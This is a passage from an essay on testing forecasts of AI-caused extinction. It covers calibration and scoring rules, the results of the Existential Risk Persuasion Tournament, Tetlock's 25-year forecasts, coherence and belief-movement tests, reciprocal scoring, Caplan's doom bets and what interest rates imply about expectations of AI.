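Here *b* is the base rate, the share of forecast events that happened. Discrimination measures how far the observed frequencies in a forecaster's bins lie from *b*. Both forecasters have zero calibration error and the same *b*(1 − *b*) = 0.09, but his discrimination is zero and hers is 0.0225. If both also gave doom a 10% chance, his figure would mean only that he gives every event 10%.

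Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become almost perfectly calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, without knowing anything about the process that produces them. If she follows a fixed rule, an opponent who controls the rain can ruin her record. He can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever she is about to say less than 50%, and keep the day dry otherwise. She can defeat him by choosing at random between two neighbouring values, such as 40% and 41%, after he has settled the weather.

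She does this by keeping a separate tally for each value she uses. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of her "40%" days and on less than 41% of her "41%" days. Another wet day would worsen the tally for 40% but improve the one for 41%, and a dry day would do the opposite. If she chooses randomly between the two values with the right weights, these effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the weather does. She can always find such a pair, unless one of her values is already exactly right, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low. Her calibration curve will end up close to the diagonal even though she has learned nothing about rain. She would earn much less credit under a scoring rule such as Brier's, which also rewards discrimination.

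### How many questions would expose an exaggerated risk?

Scoring rules also work poorly for rare events. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter Normal Tech, illustrate this with a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G also knows it but never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is the better forecaster by construction, but how many questions would F need to have a 95% chance of outscoring G?

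Tail risks are events of very low probability and very large harm. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that detecting whether a forecaster systematically overestimates them would take on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect this bias from a track record, which is one of their reasons for thinking that governments should not base policy on such estimates.

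Their calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. Luck then dominates the comparison, because a 50% chance that happens to turn out in F's favor affects her score far more than G's small exaggerations affect his. But scorers can give both forecasters the same questions, as tournaments do. F and G then report the same number and get the same score on every question with a true probability of at least 1%, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison.

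The arithmetic for shared questions is not Narayanan and Kapoor's, but it takes only a few lines. Let *ε* be G's floor of 0.01 and *p* the true probability of an event, with *p* below *ε*. F's lead is the amount by which her logarithmic penalty is lower than G's:

If the event happens: ln(*p*/*ε*), which is negative, so G gains
If it does not: ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *ε*)) ≈ *ε* − *p*, so F gains

The event happens with probability *p*, so F's expected lead is about *p* ln(*p*/*ε*) + *ε* − *p*. Averaged over all values of *p* between 0 and *ε*, this is *ε*/4. The variance of the lead, which measures its spread across questions, is also about *ε*/4. Only a fraction *ε* of the questions fall below the floor, so the mean and variance per question asked are each *ε*²/4.

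After *N* questions, F's total lead has a mean of *Nε*²/4 and a standard deviation of √(*Nε*²/4). Her chance of being ahead reaches 95% when the mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

*Nε*²/4 = 1.645 × √(*Nε*²/4)
*Nε*²/4 = 1.645² ≈ 2.71
*N* ≈ 10.8/*ε*² ≈ 110,000

If every question has a true probability below 1%, all of them are useful, and *N* falls to 10.8/*ε*, or about 1,100. The same method works for the Brier score, with a mean of *ε*³/3 and a variance of *ε*⁴/3 per question asked.

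| Questions F and G answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different ones (Narayanan and Kapoor's orders of magnitude) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different ones, with the constants they leave out | About 2 billion | About 2 trillion |
| The same ones, true probabilities from 0 to 100% | About 110,000 | About 81,000 |
| The same ones, all with true probabilities under 1% | About 1,100 | About 810 |

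These figures for shared questions are slightly too optimistic because they rely on the normal distribution, which is only a rough approximation when so few of the unlikely events (about five of 1,100) would happen. An exact calculation gives F about a 93% chance of being ahead on the logarithmic score. Real forecasters also don't know the true probabilities, and their errors would add to the noise.

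Gross exaggeration shows up sooner. If G says 1% about events that have a one-in-a-million chance, and F gives the correct figure, about 300 independent non-events favour F by 20 to 1. But if the lowest probability G ever gave were 1 in 10,000, reaching 20 to 1 would take about 30,000 non-events.

So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty when they call this kind of error undetectable, but 1,100 suitable questions is still a lot. The questions would have to be independent and have clear answers, and the scorer would need some reason to think their true probabilities were under 1%. Even an ordinary season of forecasting often fails to show which of two skilled groups is better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams had been equally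 good, chance would have produced a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, which was statistically significant.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring pushes forecasters towards higher numbers. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is infinite for giving 0% to something that happens, but tiny for saying 1% when the true risk is one in a million. Suppose a forecaster thinks the real risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%. Under a proper scoring rule, she gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 1%, even though she thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is a hundred times lower. So her 1% doesn't mean "the risk is probably about 1%". But it isn't an exaggeration, because the mean is also the right number for deciding how much to spend on protection.

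This arithmetic doesn't show whether skill on one kind of question carries over to another. F could beat G on 110,000 questions about elections, earthquakes and share prices and still be wrong about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record would not convince anyone to expect aliens. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND, makes the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Good calibration on next year's test scores does not guarantee good calibration on when AGI will arrive, and no forecast of AGI has yet resolved. The review cites an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI,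 in which the dates experts gave looked no different from those given by non-experts or those in past predictions that had already failed.

### The tournament's first results

The 2022 tournament offers the most direct evidence on whether accuracy on short-range questions carries over to odds of extinction, because the same people gave both kinds of forecast. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them were about how well AI systems would do on difficult tests. The summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

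| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
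| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The four results are far from independent, since one mistake about how fast language models would improve could explain them all. If it does, the evidence is closer to a single result that favours the experts by 2 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

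The experts did not do better overall. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in the technologies they study, and AI was the field where it happened. Their better forecasts on AI would then come partly from general optimism about technology, as well as from knowledge of AI.

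Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. The no-change rule's success shows the limits of a track record. Applied to human extinction, the rule gives a probability of zero every year, however dangerous the world becomes, and its accuracy on hydrogen prices is no reason to believe that forecast.

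The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. With 169 participants and 38 questions, the test would probably have detected a strong relationship but would often miss a true correlation as weak as 0.1. So these data don't support choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% based on which group has been better at prediction.

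Underestimating AI progress would matter for extinction risk if the superforecasters gave low odds mainly because they expected slow progress. In a post written with the institute, Hadshar reports a post-tournament survey that partly tests this. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. When they had to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, though this question did not specify that AI had to be the cause. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Assuming AGI therefore narrowed the gap between the groups from a factor of about nine to six. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived, and scores on mathematics tests provide very little evidence about that.

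### Predicting what other forecasters will say

The tournament's organisers also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Participants predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions scored best. People with better scores gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all the experts.

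Hadshar points out that forecasters who better predict other people's forecasts also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but that nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones. The superforecasters' advantage over the experts came from predicting other superforecasters, as both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so they may just know each other's views.

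Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method depends on effort bringing forecasters closer to the truth. They doubt that it does for AI extinction, because there is so little evidence to find. Now that the tournament's medians are public, a participant in a future tournament could score well by starting from them and making small adjustments. The estimates might then converge even if nobody had learned anything about the risk.

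### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

Three years is short compared with the deadlines on most stated odds of doom. The forum post *How feasible is long range forecasting* reports that Luke Muehlhauser, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found it hard to learn much from old forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead. Many were too vague to judge, and others were precise but hard to check. Forecasters had also rarely said how confident they were. For example, a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 was only slightly too high, but it came without a probability, so it can't contribute to a calibration curve.

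Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) had better data in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for probabilities of events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of these forecasts resolved in 2022. Both groups judged whether particular countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also judged whether borders would change or regions secede. Tetlock and colleagues classed people as experts on a topic if it was a large part of their professional work.

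They compared the forecasters with the rule of always predicting no change and the rule of always giving the base rate. The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used frequencies that were not known until 2022. The table gives average Brier scores, and lower scores are better.

| Topic and range | Experts | Non-experts | Base-rate rule | No-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
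| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts forecast more accurately than non-experts over both 10 and 25 years. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. The two groups had almost the same calibration error (0.002 for experts and 0.003 for non-experts). The experts did better because their discrimination was twice as high (0.046 against 0.023), so a calibration curve alone would not have shown most of their advantage.

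The study is good evidence that some people can forecast some things decades ahead, but it also shows how narrow such skill can be. Expertise made no difference on borders, although borders and nuclear weapons are both topics in world politics and the participants used the same method for both. The nuclear result rests on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a chance, and acknowledge that they were asking easy questions in a calm period of history.

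A more serious limitation for stated odds of doom is that participants could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and Tetlock told them to round anything below 5% down to zero. About 65% of answers were zero. Forecasts of 0.38% and 3% would both be recorded as zero, so the study can't show whether anyone is good at telling them apart.

In 1997 Tetlock also asked about an event with no precedent since 1945, the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. Experts on nuclear proliferation gave it an average of 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while non-experts gave 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. But Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have done worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. They also note that we can't tell from a single run of history whether the true risk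 was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 peaceful years is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, so that outcome is only 3.6 times as likely if the risk is negligible.

The group with the better record gave nearly the same odds as the other group for the more distant future. For the hundred years to 2097, the experts' average probability of nuclear use was 40% and the non-experts' was 42%.

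### How the panels have done since

Newer forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low as well. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

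A reader's comment on that post makes the miss look smaller. The set contained only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, four other models had each solved at least one and together had solved three, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total. Even so, the median forecast of 14% for all of 2026 was plainly too low.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. They can see unreleased systems and decide what to build next, which helps them predict progress but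 helps much less in judging whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

Experts have not always been better than professional forecasters at predicting AI progress. The machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests on AI benchmarks in 2021 and again for 2023. Grey and Segerie report that forecasters underestimated progress both times, but experts underestimated it even more. Which group has the better record therefore depends on which contests one considers.

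Another set of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. If he has, that will be more evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI progress. The questions about catastrophe will be much less informative. Superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 and experts gave 0.35%, so if that doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio will favor the superforecasters by only 1.003 to 1.

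### How much weight should a record get?

AI forecasters may make it easier to study how far skill carries over from one kind of question to another. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that developers can give such a system only the information available at some past date and ask it to forecast events whose outcomes they already know. An AI could take a test with 110,000 questions many times, though a single attempt would exhaust a human forecaster.

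Early evidence on whether forecasting skill carries over to other kinds of questions is discouraging. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They have improved since, and a new test is under way. But if skill can weaken when a question becomes conditional, it could weaken much more when the subject changes from elections to the end of humanity.

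A good record on other forecasts deserves some weight. Tetlock and colleagues describe the argument that ignoring top forecasters completely would require certainty that some break in history had made all of their past performance irrelevant. Few people could justify such certainty. Superforecasters can also see further ahead than ordinary forecasters, at least over short periods. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

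A simple formula shows what partial trust implies. Let *c* be the probability that a forecaster's skill carries over to AI extinction. If it does, a reader adopts the forecaster's number *a*, and if it doesn't, she keeps her own number *b*. Her overall probability is then

*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*

Suppose the reader's own estimate is 10% and a superforecaster with an excellent record says 0.4%. If she is 90% sure that the skill carries over, her new estimate should be 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.4%. That is far below her original estimate but more than three times the superforecaster's. If she is only 50% sure, it should be 5.2%. Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, makes the general point that when the estimated risk is very low, the chance of error in the assessment often matters more than the assessment itself.

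A good record can make an alarming forecast somewhat more convincing even to people who doubt that the skill carries over, but it can support a very reassuring forecast only if they are nearly sure that it does. If the reader starts at 0.4% and the forecaster with the excellent record says 10%, a 10% chance that the skill carries over is enough to bring her to the same 1.4%.

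## Can the odds be tested before the outcome is known?

A person's track record on other questions is indirect evidence about her p(doom). Four tests apply to the odds themselves, before the outcome is known. They check whether her probabilities fit together, whether she changes her mind too much, how well she predicts other skilled forecasters, and which bets she will take. A p(doom) can pass all four and still be badly wrong, but each test can catch a particular kind of mistake.

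### Do the numbers fit together?

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. A person's odds of doom by 2050 can't exceed her odds of doom by 2100, because any catastrophe before 2050 also happens before 2100. Her odds that AI causes extinction can't exceed her odds of extinction from all causes. If she divides the future into five boxes, as the invented forecaster Anna did, the probabilities she gives them have to total 100%.

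A forecaster whose odds are incoherent will score worse than he could have, whatever happens. Suppose a man gives extinction a 10% chance by 2050 and an 8% chance by 2100, and a woman gives it 9% by each date. The table shows each person's total Brier score on the two questions.

| What happens | His score (10%, 8%) | Her score (9%, 9%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extinction by 2100 | 0.0164 | 0.0162 |
| Extinction between 2050 and 2100 | 0.8564 | 0.8362 |
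| Extinction by 2050 | 1.6564 | 1.6562 |

We can already calculate that her penalty is smaller in every case. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a smaller penalty in every case. But her advantage can be tiny, and her 9% may be as far from the truth as his figures.

Conditional probabilities allow a more demanding check. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, and says that if it does, there is a 50% chance that it will have killed everyone by then. These two numbers imply a p(doom) of at least 30% by 2040. If she also puts her p(doom) by 2040 at 10%, she has to change at least one of the three numbers, though the check doesn't show which.

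Published group estimates often meet the requirement that a narrower event be given no higher odds than a broader one that includes it. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) gives the 2022 tournament's figures for all causes together. The experts put extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 20%. The superforecasters said 1% and 9%. Their estimates for extinction through AI alone were lower than for extinction from all causes, at 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, a narrower question drew higher answers than a broader one, but different people answered the two questions, so this doesn't show that any individual was incoherent.

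Karger also describes a later project with 22 people whom the institute chose because they disagreed. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the groups said 40% and 30%. Each group's two estimates are coherent, although the groups' estimates for 2100 differ by a factor of 250.

### How much should a belief move?

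A rational person's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expected next year's evidence to raise her p(doom) from 10% to 20% on average, she would already have reason to say 20%.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to AI in a 2023 essay. Dangers often feel more real when people meet them than when they read about them. Someone who can foresee that talking to a much stronger AI will frighten her should therefore be more frightened already. If people get this right, Carlsmith writes, a system like GPT-5 will on average leave them "just as scared as we are now". He now gives less weight to his gut feeling, which was more sceptical of doom than his reasoning.

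Carlsmith also points out that the rule allows the likely direction of a change to be predictable, as long as a less likely change in the other direction is large enough to balance it. Suppose a woman puts the odds of catastrophe at 10% and is waiting for the result of an important safety test. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the result will lower her estimate to 5%, and a 10% chance that it will raise it to 55%. She will very probably become less worried, but her average future estimate is still 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%.

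The rule is strictest for people with very low estimates. Someone whose p(doom) is 1% can give at most a 2% chance to ever having good reason to raise it to 50%, because 2% of 50% is already 1%. So she can't consistently hold a 1% estimate and also say that the next generation of models may well raise it to 50%.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the same idea into a test of how much people change their minds. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. To see why, let *p* be her probability now and *q* her probability after the next piece of evidence. Then

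movement − reduction
= (*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)]
= (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

On average *q* equals *p*, so the last line averages zero. People who change their minds a lot should therefore end up closer to certainty on average.

Consider a researcher whose p(doom) rises from 10% to 50% after an alarming incident and falls back to 10% a year later.

| Change | Movement | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Reduction |
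|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| 50% to 10% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

She has moved by 0.32 and is exactly as uncertain as when she started, which could easily happen to a rational person. Starting from 10%, she has up to a 20% chance of reaching 50%. From there, she has up to a 5/9 chance of falling back to 10%, since her probability of survival would have to rise from 50% to 90%. The round trip can therefore have a probability as high as 0.20 × 5/9, or one in nine. Augenblick and Rabin's test for a single person is very cautious. They show that the total movement of a rational person who starts at 10% will exceed 1.64 at most 5% of the time, and passing that threshold would take six of these round trips.

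Changes in many people's odds, taken together, are much more informative than one person's, because chance swings should balance out. Augenblick and Rabin suggest pooling data until the total movement is at least 3, which ten people would reach if each went from 10% to 50% and back. If they did so independently, and no one else's growing certainty offset their swings, overreaction would be the natural explanation. But if all ten were responding to the same news, they would provide little more evidence than one person.

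Augenblick and Rabin found some overreaction among more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified, and those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. Much AI news, such as a new test score or a resignation, is weak evidence about extinction, so people who follow it closely may revise their p(doom) too often. They may also be too slow to respond to strong evidence.

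The movement test would be hard to apply to public statements. Someone who says 10% for extinction in March and 20% for takeover in June may not have changed her mind. Random reporting errors also add movement, and rounding can too. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 10% raised measured movement to about 9% above the reduction in uncertainty. And someone who says 99% every year passes the test, because her movement and her reduction in uncertainty are both zero.

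### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-range questions, gives forecasters a reason to work hard on questions whose outcomes will come too late to score. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate teams. Each forecaster's prize depends on how close she comes to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to look carefully for the truth, her best guess at their answer is her own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer that people can settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

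Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could settle on any of several answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, who win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no forecaster could gain by changing only her own answer. But if one always does the serious modelling and the other two know it, they have to do it too in order to win.

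The choice of panel matters too. Karger told Rodriguez that if forecasters had to predict what a random person in New York would say about a complex question, they might do best to answer 50%, whatever they themselves believed.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned people to three groups. People in the first group could win money for accuracy, those in the second for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and those in the third by lottery. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where more negative is better.

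| Reward | Error of central forecast | Error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as rewarding accuracy directly (*p* = 0.40). On the second measure, it did slightly worse than rewarding accuracy (*p* = 0.03) but still better than the lottery. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But the questions resolved within weeks, and forecasters could find past figures for all of them.

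A second study shows that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

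For AI risk, future participants can also aim at the tournament's published medians. A simplified version of Karger and colleagues' model shows what this does to honesty. Suppose a forecaster wants to be close both to her own estimate *t* and to the median *m* that she expects from the panel. If she gives these aims the weights *a* and *b*, she minimises

*a*(*f* − *t*)² + *b*(*f* − *m*)²

by reporting

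*f* = (*at* + *bm*) / (*a* + *b*)

If she knows nothing about the panel, her best guess for *m* is *t*, and she reports *t*. But suppose she believes the probability is 10%, expects the panel to repeat a published figure of 0.4%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about reporting her own view. She then reports (10% + 9 × 0.4%)/10, or about 1.4%. The organisers would think she roughly agrees with the panel, although her own estimate is 25 times the panel's.

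Private information causes a similar difficulty. A researcher who has seen an alarming result inside an AI company would score best by ignoring it if the other team doesn't know about it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with an obscure foreign article, but less with a company secret. After the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though by only about 15% on average.

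Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock support the method but allow that it may not help with forecasts about the distant future. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, they argue that it would be worth using even if the gains were modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

### Bets that pay the pessimist first

An ordinary bet on extinction fails because anyone who bet on it would not be alive to collect. The economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by paying his opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, $100 in advance (*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, 2017). If AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. The world counts as still existing if any biological humans are "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Caplan wins even if they have permanently lost control of their future.

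The bet amounts to a loan that Yudkowsky repays only if humanity survives. Let *d* be the probability of extinction on these terms and *r* the yearly interest rate after inflation. Over 13 years, both sides break even when

(1 − *d*) × 200 = 100 × (1 + *r*)¹³
*d* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2

At a real interest rate of 2%, *d* is about 35%. At 5% it is about 6%, and at 5.5% it is roughly zero, because $100 in the bank would double anyway. Caplan describes the deal as mainly a bet that real rates will stay below 5.5%.

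The bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky's probability of extinction by 2030 was above 35%, because he wouldn't have to repay a bank loan either if everyone died. If he could borrow $100 at 2% above inflation, he would owe the bank about $129 in 2030 instead of owing Caplan $200, so the bank would be the better deal however likely he thought extinction was. But someone who could borrow only at 8% above inflation would gain from Caplan's offer even with a p(doom) of zero. Yudkowsky also had another motive. He asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets, because he would much rather the world survived.

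Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second taker, Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. The bet has less than four years to run, so he breaks even if the chance of the world ending before then is about 46%, assuming a real interest rate of 2%, or about 40%, assuming 5%. This is a much stronger commitment than Yudkowsky's. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, about another of his bets, Colbourn put AGI zero to five years away and the chance of doom given AGI at about 90%. His opponent put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. Two people who disagree this much would both accept any break-even point between their estimates, so their bet shows which side of that point each is on but not how far from it.

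Even this evidence is weak because the stakes are small. An optimist is reluctant to bet much when he has to trust someone who expects the world to end to keep enough money to repay him. Caplan also thinks a sincere AI doomer would borrow heavily to enjoy the final years, and he says he has never met a doomer who claimed to be doing this. But a pessimist may want to spend her time and money on preventing the disaster, and unless she is certain of doom, she has to consider what she would owe if it didn't come.

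Prediction markets can't use Caplan's trick so easily, because a contract that pays out after extinction is worthless to its holder. Its price can still stay above zero, because betting against it earns little. If the contract costs 7 cents, a trader who is certain that humanity will survive can pay 93 cents for the opposite side and collect $1. Over six years that earns her about 1.2% a year, so she may not bother. A 2024 copy of a play-money market page, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, listed two almost identical questions on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2030, one at 7% and the other at 12%. The second was due to be cancelled in 2027, before anyone could win on the outcome, so traders had little reason to correct the difference.

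### Do interest rates reveal what investors expect?

Caplan has also bet on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy at all. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky can win if a dramatic change, good or bad, comes by the end of 2044. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) look for a similar bet in the bond market, where investors have far more at stake. They argue that real interest rates should be high if investors expect either doom or explosive growth soon.

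People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. People who expect to be much richer soon also have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. In both cases borrowers have to offer more interest to attract lenders. A simple textbook version of the argument assumes that someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. Let *δ* be the yearly chance of doom, *g* the yearly growth of consumption, and *ρ* people's ordinary impatience. A saver gives up a dollar today only if the interest makes up for all three:

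1 + *r* = (1 + *ρ*)(1 + *g*) / (1 − *δ*)

The figures below use this formula with an impatience of 1% a year. They are illustrations, not Chow and colleagues' own estimates.

| What investors expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth, no doom | 3.0% |
| 2% growth, 1% chance of doom per decade | 3.1% |
| 2% growth, 10% chance of doom per decade | 4.1% |
| 2% growth, 50% chance of doom per decade | 10.4% |
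| 2% growth, 95% chance of doom per decade | 39% |
| 30% growth, no doom | 31% |

Chow and colleagues observed in 2023 that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Their explanation was that either prices reflect what investors collectively know, as the efficient market hypothesis holds, and transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

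On either explanation, investors in 2023 were not acting as if they expected explosive growth or near-certain doom. The argument is much less informative about moderate odds. Raising the chance of doom from 1% to 10% per decade adds only one percentage point to the interest rate, and government borrowing or central bank policy can easily hide a change of that size. A sharp rise in rates would also be ambiguous, because investors might expect either disaster or great wealth.

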